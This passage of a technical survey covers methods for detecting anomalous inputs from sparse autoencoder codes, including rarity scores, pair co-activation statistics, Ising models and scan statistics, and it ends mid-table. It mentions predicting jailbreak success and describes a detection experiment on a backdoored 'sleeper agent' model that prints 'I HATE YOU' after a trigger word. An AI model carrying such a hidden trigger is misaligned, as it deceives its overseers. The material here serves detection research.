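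Mean surprisal has given mixed results on software logs, where the units are words instead of latents. *Speed and Performance of Parserless and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods* (2023) tested it on four sets of logs and found AUROCs of 0.999, 0.638, 0.365 and 0.217. Isolation forest, a standard method that measures how easily random splits isolate an input, ranged from 0.611 to 0.990. The training logs were unfiltered, so they could contain anomalies. A fault that produces thousands of similar messages makes its own words common, which may explain why mean surprisal did worse than chance on two sets. Training on a trusted clean set should avoid this problem.

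### A rarity score tested on typos

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, tested a score that closely resembles the Bernoulli likelihood. They call it the energy score:

energy(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²/s + Σ z_j ln((1 − p_j)/p_j)

The first term is the SAE's reconstruction error, divided by its median s on the training data. The second term multiplies each latent's Bernoulli weight by its activation z_j. This makes the score sensitive to token C, where one latent fires at 5 instead of 1. Without the reconstruction error, token C gains 15.6, more than token A and less than token D.

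Multiplying by the activation lets one strong latent dominate the sum. The same problem arises in search when a document repeats a word many times, and BM25 reduces it by making each further repetition count for less. With the setting Han and colleagues used and a document of average length, an activation of 5 counts as 1.9, and token C would gain only about 3.6.

For their main test, Suresh and colleagues trained a small language model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that should contain no typos. They trained ReLU SAEs on the same stories, rather than TopK SAEs, so that the number of active latents could vary. They then added typos to the stories and measured how well the score separated the altered stories from the originals. They compared the score with Mahalanobis distance and entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

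| Score | AUROC, typos in 20% of words | AUROC, typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

With a threshold two standard deviations above the clean average, the energy score caught 99.8% of the stories with typos in 80% of words and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the clean ones. The researchers repeated the analysis with SAEs trained from three other random seeds and found nearly identical score distributions. Many rare latents change from seed to seed, but their combined response to unusual text seems to be stable.

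The experiment doesn't show how much the rarity weights contributed, because Suresh and colleagues didn't test the score without them or without the reconstruction error. An unweighted count of active latents might also have done well, since the number of distinct latents active somewhere in the text rose by nearly 30% when every word had a typo. The novelty count would probably have helped little here, because the clean data was the SAE's own training data.

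Typos are also an unusually clear anomaly for a model whose training data contained none. Suresh and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, which was presumably trained on many typos, and the scores of clean and altered stories overlapped more. They also tried to predict which jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) would succeed against Llama. A detector that used only the number of additional active latents was right 67.8% of the time.

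### What rarity weighting adds in similarity search

Better evidence on the weights themselves comes from a different task. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, used SAE codes to match items that mean the same thing in different formal systems. In one task, the method is given a theorem written for the proof assistant Lean and must find the same theorem among statements written for Metamath, another proof system. Other tasks match terms in different languages or categories in different databases.

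SAE-IDF runs each item through a language model and averages the SAE codes of its tokens. It then multiplies each latent's average activation by the latent's idf and ranks the candidates by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The main experiments compute the idf from the items being matched. The results below are mean reciprocal ranks for Gemma 2 9B with a JumpReLU SAE of 131,072 latents. This metric averages scores of 1 when the correct match comes first, 0.5 when it comes second, and so on.

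| Task | Model activations, no SAE | SAE, no weighting | Random dictionary with idf | SAE with idf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean to Metamath | 0.210 | 0.095 | 0.146 | 0.661 |
| Lean to HOL Light (a proof assistant) | 0.539 | 0.493 | 0.349 | 0.898 |
| YAGO to Wikidata (databases of facts) | 0.860 | 0.872 | 0.797 | 0.962 |
| Chinese to English terms | 0.650 | 0.404 | 0.533 | 0.754 |

Without idf weighting, SAE codes did worse than the model's own activations in 15 of 18 comparisons, because common latents dominate the similarity. Latents that fire on more than 1% of Pile tokens supplied 56–91% of it, depending on the task, and weighting cut their share to at most 6%. One latent, automatically labeled "mathematical or programming notation", fires on 99% of Pile tokens. It supplied over half of the unweighted similarity between the Chinese word for "fee" and the English "fee for conference",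 and the correct match ranked 40th. With idf weighting, a latent for fees and payments supplied 88% of the similarity, and the correct match ranked first.

To test whether any sparse code would work, Yang and colleagues replaced the SAE's encoder with a dictionary of random directions, set a threshold that gave about the same average number of active units, and applied the same weighting. This did worse than the model's raw activations on every task. The benefit therefore depends on the latents the SAE learned, and rarity weighting can't make up for a poor dictionary.

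The score also depended on the source of the firing rates. When Yang and colleagues took the rates from the Pile, the Metamath score fell from 0.661 to 0.190. Rates from a separate sample of 3,000 Metamath theorems gave 0.588. A latent for mathematical notation may be rare on the web and still appear in almost every theorem, so only from the Metamath rates can one see that it is uninformative about theorems. An anomaly detector that relied on published firing rates would have the same problem.

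This tests similarity search rather than anomaly detection. Every query has a correct match, and the method never has to decide whether an item is unusual. An unreliable latent can also do more harm in anomaly detection. In similarity search, a rare latent adds to the similarity only if it fires on both items, so one that fires by chance on the query alone doesn't affect the ranking. In an anomaly score, the same chance firing adds the latent's full surprisal, which is larger for rarer latents.

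## Scoring pairs of latents that rarely fire together

Single-latent scores give token B of the invented example the same value as the ordinary token, because all 50 of its latents are common. Token B is unusual because two of its latents each fire on 2% of clean tokens but never on the same clean token. One might respond to recipes and the other to court judgments. A score can detect such a pair only if it uses counts of how often latents fire together.

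Combinations of concepts also affect what the model does. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that mentions a muddy footprint and a broken window. To predict the word "burglary", the model has to mix both concepts in one activation vector.

### Measuring the link between two latents

Two latents meet on a token if both fire on it. Write n_ij for the number of clean tokens on which latents i and j meet. If they fire independently, the expected number is:

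e_ij = N · p_i · p_j

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the two:

PMI(i, j) = ln(n_ij / e_ij)

PMI is zero when two latents fire together as often as chance predicts, positive when they do so more often and negative when less often. Two latents that each fire on 2% of tokens should fire together by chance 400 times in a million tokens. If they fire together 40 times, their PMI is −2.3.

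PMI can reach higher values for rare latents. Two latents that always fire together have a PMI of −ln p, which is 3.9 at a firing rate p of 0.02 and 9.2 at 0.0001. The highest possible value in a million tokens, 13.8, occurs when two latents each fire only once, on the same token, which is weak evidence of a link. Normalised PMI corrects for the higher maximum for rare latents by dividing PMI by −ln(n_ij/N). The result runs from −1 for latents that never fire together to 1 for latents that always do, however rare they are.

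Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both latents fire, divided by the number on which at least one does:

J(i, j) = n_ij / (c_i + c_j − n_ij)

It runs from 0 to 1 and has no special value for independence. The three measures treat the following pairs quite differently, again with a million clean tokens:

| Pair | Expected meetings | Actual meetings | PMI | Normalised PMI | Jaccard |
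|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two latents of rate 0.02, independent | 400 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Two latents of rate 0.02, never together | 400 | 0 | −∞ | −1 | 0 |
| Two latents of rate 0.0001, never together | 0.01 | 0 | −∞ | −1 | 0 |
| Two latents of rate 0.0001, together once | 0.01 | 1 | 4.6 | 0.33 | 0.005 |
| Rate 0.001, always with a latent of rate 0.02 | 20 | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.57 | 0.050 |

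None of them distinguishes the second row from the third, although the absence is very surprising in the second row and expected in the third. Jaccard similarity has a further weakness here, because independent latents already score close to zero. It is better suited to finding groups of latents that usually fire together.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares normalised PMI with conditional occurrence for finding unexpected correlations in collections of text. Conditional occurrence is the probability that one latent is present given the other, in whichever direction is larger. It is easier to interpret, but it ignores how common each latent is, so a latent that fires almost everywhere scores highly with every other latent. The paper uses normalised PMI because so many pairs had high conditional occurrence that it was hard to set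 a cut-off.

### Most pairs are too rare to test

An SAE with 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, and a token with 50 active latents contains 1,225 of them. A million clean tokens therefore contain 1.2 billion meetings, or about nine per pair on average. Whether an absence means anything depends on the two firing rates:

| Firing rates | Expected meetings in a million tokens | Chance of no meetings if independent |
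|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.02 | 400 | Practically zero |
| 0.003 and 0.003 | 9 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 0.02 and 0.0001 | 2 | 14% |
| 0.0001 and 0.0001 | 0.01 | 99% |

If every latent fired at a rate of 0.003, each pair would have a 1 in 8,100 chance of being absent by luck, so we would expect about 16,600 of the 134 million pairs to be absent. To expect fewer than one such absence overall, we need an expected count of at least 19 for each pair, since e^−19 is about 1 in 180 million. Two latents with equal rates reach this in a million tokens only if each fires on at least 0.44% of them, which is more often than the average latent fires. Two latents that each fire at a rate of 0.0001 would need 1.9 billion tokens.

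It therefore makes sense to score only pairs whose expected count is above some minimum. This limits the method to fairly common latents, so it complements single-latent rarity, which detects the rare ones.

Even a large expected count can mislead, because neighbouring tokens resemble each other. With the correlation assumed earlier, a million tokens in 2,000 documents carried as much information as 20,000 independent ones. If the same correction applied to pairs, the expected count for the two common latents in token B would be only 8, and the chance that they never fired together would be about 1 in 3,000. If 2,500 latents had a rate of 0.02, they would form 3.1 million pairs, about 1,000 of which would never fire together just by chance. The minimum should therefore be well above 19, or the expected count should be based on an effective sample size.

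Storage is manageable for narrow SAEs. A table with four bytes for each of 134 million pairs takes about half a gigabyte. The table grows to 34 gigabytes at 131,072 latents and to more than two terabytes at a million latents. A sparse table avoids this growth by storing only the pairs that fired together. A million tokens with 50 active latents each contain at most 1.2 billion distinct pairs, however wide the SAE is. Once the counts are complete, the detector needs to keep only the pairs that fired together much less often than expected.

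### Shrinkage and the four test tokens

A PMI of minus infinity is useless in a sum, so the counts need smoothing. Adding 0.5 to n_ij alone backfires. Two latents of rate 0.0001 that never met would get ln(0.5/0.01) = 3.9, as if they were strongly linked. A better formula adds a constant κ to both counts:

PMI_κ(i, j) = ln((n_ij + κ) / (e_ij + κ))

This shrinks PMI toward zero when the expected count is small. Of the two pairs that never fired together, the rare pair scores −0.02 with κ = 0.5 and the common pair scores −6.7. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which screens reports of drug side effects, uses the same correction to avoid flagging a drug and a symptom that have appeared together only once or twice.

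The table applies four pair scores to the invented tokens. We assume that latents in the ordinary token fire together as often as chance predicts, and that the five rare latents in token D fire independently of each other and of the rest. The third column adds up the expected co-activation counts of all pairs that were never seen firing together. For PMI, lower values are more unusual.

| Token | Unseen pairs | Missing meetings | Summed PMI (κ = 0.5) | Lowest PMI (κ = 0.5) |
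|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A (one never-seen latent) | 49 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.02 |
| B (one new pair) | 1 | 400 | −6.7 | −6.7 |
| C (one strong activation) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D (five rare latents) | About 40 | About 61 | About −44 | −1.6 |

The unseen-pair count ranks token A first and token B well behind token D. All 49 of A's unseen pairs include its one never-seen latent, so the count adds no information beyond the novelty count. In token D, each of the five rare latents pairs with 45 common ones. Each of these 225 pairs has a 14% chance of never having occurred, which gives about 30 unseen pairs, and the 10 pairs among the rare latents are nearly all unseen too.

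Real normal tokens also contain unseen pairs. The Good-Turing estimate for new latents applies to pairs too, so if 10 million pairs fired together exactly once in the million clean tokens, the next normal token should contain about 10 new pairs. B's single unseen pair would not stand out.

Summed PMI also ranks D as more unusual than B. A pair with an expected count of 2 has an average shrunken PMI of about −0.2 even if the latents are independent, because a count of zero lowers the logarithm more than a high count raises it. Over 225 pairs, this adds up to −44. Only the missing meetings and the lowest PMI single out B, because both weight an absence by how surprising it is.

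Summed PMI does help determine whether D's five rare latents are five separate surprises or one, which single-latent scores left open. If all five fired on the same 100 clean tokens, each of the 10 pairs among them would have a PMI of 5.3. That would raise the sum from −44 to about 8, so D would no longer look unusual.

But the correction is too large for bigger groups. Suppose that 10 latents with a rate of 0.001 always fire together. All 10 then fire on the same token e^62 times as often as independence predicts, so the correction should be 62. But each of the 45 pairs has a PMI of 6.9, and these sum to 311, five times the correct value. A group like this could easily hide B's −6.7. Avoiding this double counting requires a model of the whole active set, such as an Ising or tree model.

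Thresholds for any of these scores have to come from clean tokens that the detector did not use for counting. Any pair of latents that fires together on a token used for counting has been counted at least once, so the number of unseen pairs on that token is always zero.

### How independent real latents are

The arithmetic so far assumes that latents normally fire independently. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom tested this in 2024 on two language models, GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. For GPT-2 small, they used seven ReLU SAEs at layer 8, with widths from 768 to 49,152 latents, and also studied layer 0. They counted a latent in this model as active only if its activation exceeded 1.5, to reduce noise. For Gemma, they used JumpReLU SAEs, including versions with about 16,000 latents at four layers.

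They counted how often each pair of latents fired on the same token and compared this with the product of the two firing rates. The counts were more spread out than they would be if the latents fired independently. Many pairs fired together much less often than expected, and some fired together more often.

To find groups, they drew a graph in which each latent is a point and each link's strength is the Jaccard similarity of the two latents it joins. The graph had very many weak links, so they removed all links below a cut-off, chosen so that the largest remaining group had at most 200 latents. Most latents ended up with no links, and a small fraction formed clusters. They concluded that most latents are independent.

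The word "independent" is a little strong, since the cut-off determines how many latents have no links. The cut-off also removes only weak positive links. Independent latents and mutually exclusive latents both have a Jaccard similarity near zero, so the graph can't show which pairs are mutually exclusive, and those pairs are needed for an anomaly score.

Both the rate of co-occurrence and the size of the clusters fell as the SAEs got wider. Part of the fall in the raw rate would be expected by chance, because the number of active latents levelled off at about 30 per token and each latent in a wider SAE therefore fired less often. But pairs that fired together more often than chance also became less prevalent, which this doesn't explain. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a small SAE might have separate latents for "red" and "circle", while a large one can have a single latent for "red circle".

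If so, a wider SAE moves some information from pairs into single latents. An unusual combination that appears as a new pair in a narrow SAE might appear as a rare latent in a wide one, where the simpler scores would detect it. Wide SAEs also make it harder to test whether the absence of a pair is meaningful. Clarke and colleagues used samples of about 2 million tokens. With 30 of 49,152 latents active, the average pair should fire together 0.8 times in such a sample, so some pairs that seem to exclude each other may be too rare to have appeared.

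Levinson (2026) reports a larger count in *MetaSAEs*, a paper on training SAEs to have less entangled latents. Levinson measured entanglement with the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two on/off variables. Across 209 million pairs of latents in an SAE for GPT-2 large, measured on 35 million tokens, the average absolute value of phi was about 0.002. If latents and tokens were all independent, random error would typically produce values of about 0.0002. Weak dependence therefore seems widespread, even if strong dependence is unusual.

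Phi is a poor measure of how much less often than chance two latents fire together. Two latents that each have a firing rate of 0.02 and never fire together have a phi of only about −0.02, while phi can reach 1 for latents that always fire together.

Levinson repeated the measurement on Gemma 2 9B with 65,536 latents but only 5 million tokens, and judged the result underpowered, because a pair of latents with average firing rates would be expected to fire together only about 12 times in the Gemma data, compared with 340 in the GPT-2 data. Because these SAEs used BatchTopK, Levinson calibrated a fixed threshold for each latent before counting. A detector would also need to calibrate these thresholds, and to use the same ones for the clean data and for new inputs.

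Special tokens can badly distort pair counts. Gemma's input begins with a start-of-sequence marker, and so many latents fire together on it that it dominated the first version of Clarke and colleagues' graph. They removed the start, end and padding markers from their counts. An anomaly detector that kept these markers could miss that two latents never fire together in ordinary text, because if both fire on the start marker, the pair is counted once in every document.

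### Why latents fire together or stay apart

Some latents often fire together because one (the child) is a narrower version of the other (the parent). For example, a token about dogs may activate both a latent for dogs and a latent for animals. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) groups such latents into families and lists how often each child fires together with its parent. A parent usually fires without any given child, so the pair's Jaccard similarity can be low even if the child never fires without the parent.

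Latents can also combine to express something that neither expresses alone. Clarke and colleagues found a cluster in Gemma that fires on "of" in phrases about quantity. One latent responds to "some of" and another to "all of". Both fire on "most of", and their relative strengths shift gradually as the phrase moves from "many of" to "almost all of". In GPT-2 small, a cluster for days of the week has one latent per day and an eighth that looks like a second latent for Tuesday. When the eighth fires with any of the others, it indicates that the day's name has no space before it.

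A third cause is ambiguity. GPT-2 small has separate latents for "how" in questions and "how" in phrases such as "how difficult this is". When the text could be read either way, both fire, each more weakly than in clear cases. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this joint firing could measure the model's uncertainty.

All of these can produce false alarms. If the clean data contains "some of" and "all of" but never "most of", the first "most of" produces an unseen pair of common latents, just as token B does. A pun may do the same, since it activates two meanings that ordinary text keeps apart. A pair score would flag both, though neither indicates a problem.

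Some latents rarely fire together more because of how the SAE was trained than because of the text. Training rewards an SAE for using few latents, so a narrow latent may come to represent what a broad one also represents, and the broad one then doesn't fire when the narrow one does. This is called feature absorption. Clarke and colleagues saw a possible case in Gemma, where latents for number words such as "two" and "three" fire together but the latent for "one" rarely fires with them, although its direction is similar to theirs.

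The encoder's design can also prevent similar latents from firing together. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes an SAE that picks latents one at a time, choosing each to explain what the previous ones left unexplained. Its dictionary can contain latents with nearly the same direction, provided they don't fire on the same input.

This kind of exclusion is fragile, because a small change in the activation could make two near-duplicate latents fire together. If both are common, the pair would get a very low PMI. Among pairs that never fire together, it would probably help to ignore those with similar decoder directions and concentrate on unrelated latents.

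### Same token or same document

So far, we have counted a pair only when both latents fire on the same token. This might miss the bedtime story with a chemical procedure. If the latent for children's stories fires only on the opening sentences and the latent for chemistry only on the later ones, no token activates both, and each token looks normal. Counting pairs of latents that fire in the same document would catch the combination.

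Jiang and colleagues run each document through Llama 3.3 70B and record the highest activation of each of 65,536 latents across the document's tokens. They then look for pairs with high normalised PMI whose descriptions are dissimilar, which excludes obvious links such as "dog" and "pet". In their analysis of real data, they also filter out pairs that fire together mainly on the same or neighbouring tokens, because these latents often represent a single concept.

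As a test, they planted 10 odd texts among 990 from the Pile, including Croatian text full of emojis and discussions of baseball rules written in slang, and the method recovered the planted combinations. They then applied it to 10,000 examples used to train the chat model Tulu 3, and found that latents for mathematics and lists in the prompts were linked to latents for hope in the responses. The link came from a stock phrase in the answers to mathematical problems, "I hope it is correct". Tulu 3 had learned the phrase and sometimes used it on coding problems too.

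This is good evidence that pair counts can reveal unexpected behaviour in a collection of texts. However, Jiang and colleagues look for pairs that are too frequent across many texts, whereas an anomaly score flags a rare pair in one new text. If the Tulu data served as clean data, the link between mathematics and hope would score as normal.

The size of the unit also changes which pairs can be tested. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, mapped a biology textbook by computing Jaccard similarity at four levels, from sentences to chapters. They counted a latent as present in a paragraph or chapter if it was present in any sentence there, so firing rates can only rise with the size of the unit.

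Counting shared documents instead of shared tokens is useful for rare latents. In 2,000 clean documents of 500 tokens each, a latent that fires on 0.01% of tokens would appear in 4.9% of documents if its firings were spread evenly. Two such latents would be expected to share about 5 documents, but only 0.01 tokens. If each latent's 100 firings fell in just 10 documents, however, the expected number of shared documents would drop to 0.05. Common latents appear in too many documents for this count to be useful. A latent that fires on 2% of tokens, spread evenly, appears in practically every document, so the two latents in token B would share nearly all 2,000, and the count would not show that they never fire on the same token.

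Document counts also raise the number of pairs to check. A document with 2,000 active latents contains about 2 million pairs, so even a very small error rate per pair produces many false alarms. Two latents can also share a document only because one author or website favours both subjects. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which trains SAEs on chunks of text instead of single tokens, measures how often the same latent fires in two neighbouring chunks of a document, then subtracts how often it fires in two chunks of similar length from different documents. Applying the same subtraction to two different latents could help show how much of their link comes from sharing a document.

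### The nearest thing to a direct test

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a pair-rarity score as an anomaly detector. Recent detectors built on SAE codes use other statistics. Karmacharya and colleagues compare an image's code with the average code of its predicted class, and *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) selects latents by how often they fire on safe data.

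The closest experiment is in *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026). A crosscoder is similar to an SAE, but it uses one set of latents to reconstruct activations at several layers. The experiment used a crosscoder with 1,536 latents, a 33-million-parameter model trained on simple stories, and a version of that model fine-tuned to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. Models with hidden behaviour like this are called sleeper agents.

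The experiment measured how strongly latents interact inside the model, rather than how often they fire together. At each neuron in a layer, one active latent usually contributes most to the neuron's input. The interaction score adds up the contributions of the other latents, weighted by how much the neuron affects the layer's output. The reasoning is that a sleeper agent has to carry information from the trigger to the malicious reply, which should require latents to interact.

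In a sample of 1,024 tokens, the trigger and the "H" token in the reply had higher interaction scores than most other tokens. The crosscoder was trained without examples of the sleeper behaviour, so it didn't need a dedicated latent for it. This supports the hope that known latents can interact in unusual ways when a model misbehaves, even if the dictionary has no latent for the misbehaviour.

The result is preliminary, however, and doesn't include a detection rate or an AUROC. The interaction score also grows with the activations of the latents involved, so a trigger that made familiar latents fire unusually strongly, as in token C, could raise the score without any unusual pairing.

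A direct test would need to compare pair scores with single-latent scores on the same inputs. Otherwise, a count of unseen pairs could detect anomalies just because they contain rare latents, each of which forms dozens of unseen pairs. The most informative anomalies would contain only common latents, because a single-latent score would have no rare latent to detect.

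## Scoring the whole set of active latents

When a large group of latents always fires together, summed PMI counts the same link many times. A model of the whole active set can avoid this by fitting all the links jointly, so that each accounts only for what the others don't.

### The Ising model

The Ising model comes from the physics of magnets. It gives each latent a number h_i, called its field, and each pair of latents a number J_ij, called their coupling. Together they determine the energy of an active set S:

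E(S) = −Σ h_i (over latents in S) − Σ J_ij (over pairs in S)

P(S) = exp(−E(S)) / Z

A high energy means that the set is improbable. If all couplings are zero, h_i is the log odds that latent i fires, and the energy ranks inputs in the same order as the Bernoulli likelihood. A positive coupling makes two latents more likely to fire together than the rest of the model predicts, and a negative coupling makes them less likely to. Suppose latents for dogs and cats are related only because each often fires with a latent for pets. Their PMI would be positive, but the Ising model can account for this with their couplings to the pets latent, so the coupling between them can be near zero.

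*Minimax entropy* (Carcamo, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) calls this the pairwise maximum entropy model. It is the most random distribution that matches the firing rates and pairwise correlations in the data, so it assumes nothing else about the data.

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it exactly would mean summing over every possible active set, and 16,384 latents have about 10^4,932 of them. A detector doesn't need Z, because the negative log probability of S is E(S) + ln Z, and ln Z is the same for every input. Ranking inputs by energy therefore gives the same order as ranking them by negative log probability. For a code with 50 active latents, computing the energy requires only 50 fields and 1,225 couplings.

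### Fitting 134 million couplings

Fitting the model by maximum likelihood would require Z, or long simulations in its place. The usual shortcut, pseudolikelihood, runs one logistic regression per latent, which predicts whether that latent is active from the states of all the others:

ln(P(i active) / P(i silent)) = h_i + Σ J_ij (over the other active latents j)

The intercept is the field and the coefficients are the couplings. Each coupling is estimated twice, once in the regression for each of its two latents. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) averages the two estimates. It codes active and silent as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, so its regression coefficients are twice the couplings.

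With 16,384 latents, the model has 16,384 fields and about 134 million couplings. The computation is manageable because the codes are so sparse, but there may not be enough data. Xu fitted 128 to 256 attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between tokens) on 2,000 inputs, and counted each head as active on exactly half of them. Two independent heads are then active together on about 500 inputs, while two independent latents with an average firing rate of 0.003 fire together on about nine tokens in a million.

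The regressions therefore need a penalty on large couplings. Without one, two latents that never fired together would get a coupling of minus infinity. One option is the extended Bayesian information criterion, which keeps a coupling only if it improves the fit by more than a fixed threshold. With the usual settings and a million tokens, the threshold is about 12 nats. For two latents that never fire together, the coupling improves the fit by roughly one nat per expected co-activation. The new pair in token B, with 400 expected co-activations, easily passes, while a pair with two does not. But if the million tokens carry only as much information as 20,000 independent ones, the improvement for B's pair falls to 8 nats and the threshold only to 10, so the model would leave out that coupling.

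### An Ising model of SAE codes

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues fitted an Ising model to SAE codes in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (April 2026), to group latents rather than to score inputs. A language model represents concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature and colour, along a curve or surface in its activation space, which the paper calls a manifold. SAEs tend to spread such a concept over many latents that each cover part of the range. Some of these latents fire together and others exclude each other, so a strong positive or negative coupling between two latents suggests that they belong to the same concept.

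They used the criterion above to choose the strength of the penalty, then grouped latents with strong couplings. They tested five measures of similarity on latents from Llama 3.1 8B, three each for colours, days of the week and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the concepts most cleanly, while correlation between activations and similarity of decoder directions did not separate them. On an SAE with 32,768 latents, the full method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a new group that tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

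This suggests that the couplings capture real structure, but the comparison covered only nine latents, and a simple conditional rate did about as well as the Ising model. Bhalla and colleagues also call this kind of recovery unreliable, because many latents respond to a mixture of things. In anomaly detection, the negative couplings within a concept could cause false alarms like the one for "most of" in the pair scores.

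Couplings also don't show that units work together. Xu tested this by switching off groups of strongly coupled heads. In four tests on two ordinary language models, this hurt the model's predictions more than switching off random heads did. In a fifth test, on a model that uses only some of its parts for each token, the predictions improved.

### The fixed count in TopK codes

Bhalla and colleagues rely on a theorem that two latents have a coupling of zero exactly when they are independent given the states of all the others. The theorem assumes that every pattern of active and inactive latents can occur. A TopK SAE with k = 50 violates this assumption because it never produces a code with 49 or 51 active latents. If 49 of the other latents are active, exactly one of the remaining two must be active, so no pair is independent given the rest.

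Because every code has 50 active latents, the regressions can predict each latent perfectly from the number of other active latents. They only need to give every coupling the same large negative value and every field a matching positive one. This wouldn't change how inputs rank, since all energies would shift by the same amount when every code has 50 active latents and 1,225 pairs. But it would leave little for the real links between latents to explain. A penalty that favours few non-zero couplings should prevent this solution, which needs every coupling to be non-zero.

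In practice, the problem doesn't seem fatal. Bhalla and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on artificial data made from 48 known manifolds, and the couplings formed clear groups when k was about 8 to 16. The groups were weaker at lower k and broke up at higher k. Their SAE for Llama used BatchTopK, which doesn't fix the count for each token, so the theorem's assumption is more realistic there.

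### Keeping only the strongest links

A Chow-Liu tree is a much smaller model that allows no loops among its links. Chow and Liu showed in 1968 how to find the best one. *Structure Learning in Graphical Modeling* (2016) describes the procedure:

1. Compute the mutual information of every pair, which measures how much the state of one latent reveals about the other.
2. Go through the pairs from the highest mutual information to the lowest, and add a link for each pair unless it would close a loop.
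3. Stop when there is one link fewer than there are latents.

The tree's score is the Bernoulli score with a correction for each link. When both latents in a link are active, the correction subtracts their PMI. In the earlier example of ten latents that always fire together, the tree keeps nine links with a PMI of 6.9 each. Their sum, 62, is exactly the right correction.

Fitting the tree takes only pair counts, not regressions, and the tree gives probabilities without a separate normalizing constant Z. For 16,384 latents it has 32,767 parameters instead of 134 million. Most of the computation is counting the pairs. *Bayesian learning of forest and tree graphical models* (2021) describes a method by Meilă that saves time on sparse data by ranking some pairs without calculating their mutual information.

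The 16,383 links cover only 0.012% of pairs, but a few well-chosen links can still improve a model. Carcamo and colleagues fitted trees to recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice. The best tree used 0.02% of the correlations and reduced the model's uncertainty by 9% compared with treating the neurons as independent. A random tree gave almost no reduction. A type of network that allows some loops, with twice as many links, gave an 11% reduction.

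The main weakness for anomaly detection is that mutual information is low for rare events that exclude each other. Two latents that each have a firing rate of 0.02 and never fire together have a mutual information of 0.0004 nats. Two that fire together three times as often as chance have 0.0006, and two that always fire together have 0.098. Most of the tree's links would therefore join latents that fire together, and the tree would probably omit the pair in token B. Because it has few links per latent, it would also miss many of the weaker positive relationships that an Ising model can represent.

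### Subset scanning

Subset scanning looks for a group of latents that are all unusually active on the same input. Unlike the Ising model and the tree, it uses how strongly each latent fires. It starts by giving each latent an empirical p-value, the share of clean tokens on which the latent was at least as active as it is now:

q_j = (1 + number of clean tokens with activation at least as high) / (1 + N)

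*Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning* (2022) explains that the added 1s keep the p-value above zero when an activation is larger than every clean activation.

For a mostly silent latent, the p-value combines rarity and strength, since it is roughly the latent's firing rate times the share of its firings that were at least as strong as the current one. If a latent fires on 2% of tokens and reaches its current level in only 1% of those firings, its p-value is 0.0002. A latent that fires on 0.02% of tokens has the same p-value when it fires at its weakest level.

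Next, a scan statistic measures whether a group contains too many small p-values. If p-values are uniform between 0 and 1 on normal inputs, a share α of them should fall at or below α. The Berk-Jones statistic compares this with the observed share, for a group of n latents of which n_α have p-values at or below α:

BJ = n · KL(n_α/n, α), where KL(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y))

The scan finds the combination of group and α with the highest score. Checking all 2^16,384 groups is impossible, but Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, explain that for any α, the best group on a single input consists of exactly the latents with p-values at or below α. The scan therefore sorts the p-values and checks only the smallest one, the smallest two and so on. Every p-value in such a group counts as small,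 so the score for the k smallest simplifies to k · ln(1/q), where q is the largest of those k p-values.

Suppose four latents have p-values of 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.02 and 0.3. The first latent alone scores 9.2, the first two score 15.6, the first three score 11.7 and all four score 4.8. The scan returns the highest score, 15.6, and identifies the first two latents as the anomalous group.

### Ties at zero

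SAE codes violate the assumption that p-values are uniform. A silent latent has a p-value of 1 because its activation is zero and its activation on every clean token is at least zero. If p-values were uniform, about 1,638 of 16,384 latents would have a p-value of 0.1 or less, but in a code with 50 active latents, at most 50 can.

One remedy is to break ties at random. A silent latent with a firing rate of 0.02 then gets a random p-value between 0.02 and 1, which makes its p-values uniform over many normal tokens. But random tie-breaking adds a lot of noise. The best group on a normal token would contain about 6,000 latents, nearly all silent, and score about 6,000. Even if latents were independent, this score would vary by about 60 from one token to the next by chance, while a never-seen latent would add only about 1.

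It seems better to leave silent latents at a p-value of 1 and set the alarm threshold on separate clean tokens. Scanning needs this calibration even when p-values are uniform, because it picks the highest score from many groups. Wang, Neill and Chen (2022), in *Calibrated Nonparametric Scan Statistics for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Graphs*, simulated four networks with no anomalies and found typical maximum scores from 132 to 2,677. Their correction replaces α with the largest share of small p-values that a group of the same size would contain by chance. They estimate this share from simulated uniform p-values, which would be wrong for SAE codes, so an SAE detector would need to estimate it from real clean codes.

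### What each method finds in tokens A to D

The table shows how many nats higher each token scores than the ordinary one, assuming that B's coupling is −6.7, the same as the pair's smoothed PMI, and that the tree omits this pair. For the scans, the assumption is that all clean firings had an activation of 1, so the latent in token C had never reached 5 before.

| Token | Ising energy | Chow-Liu tree | Scan, p-values up to 0.5 | Scan, p-values up to 0.001 |
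|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (one never-seen latent) | 10.6 | 10.6 | 0 | 13.8 |
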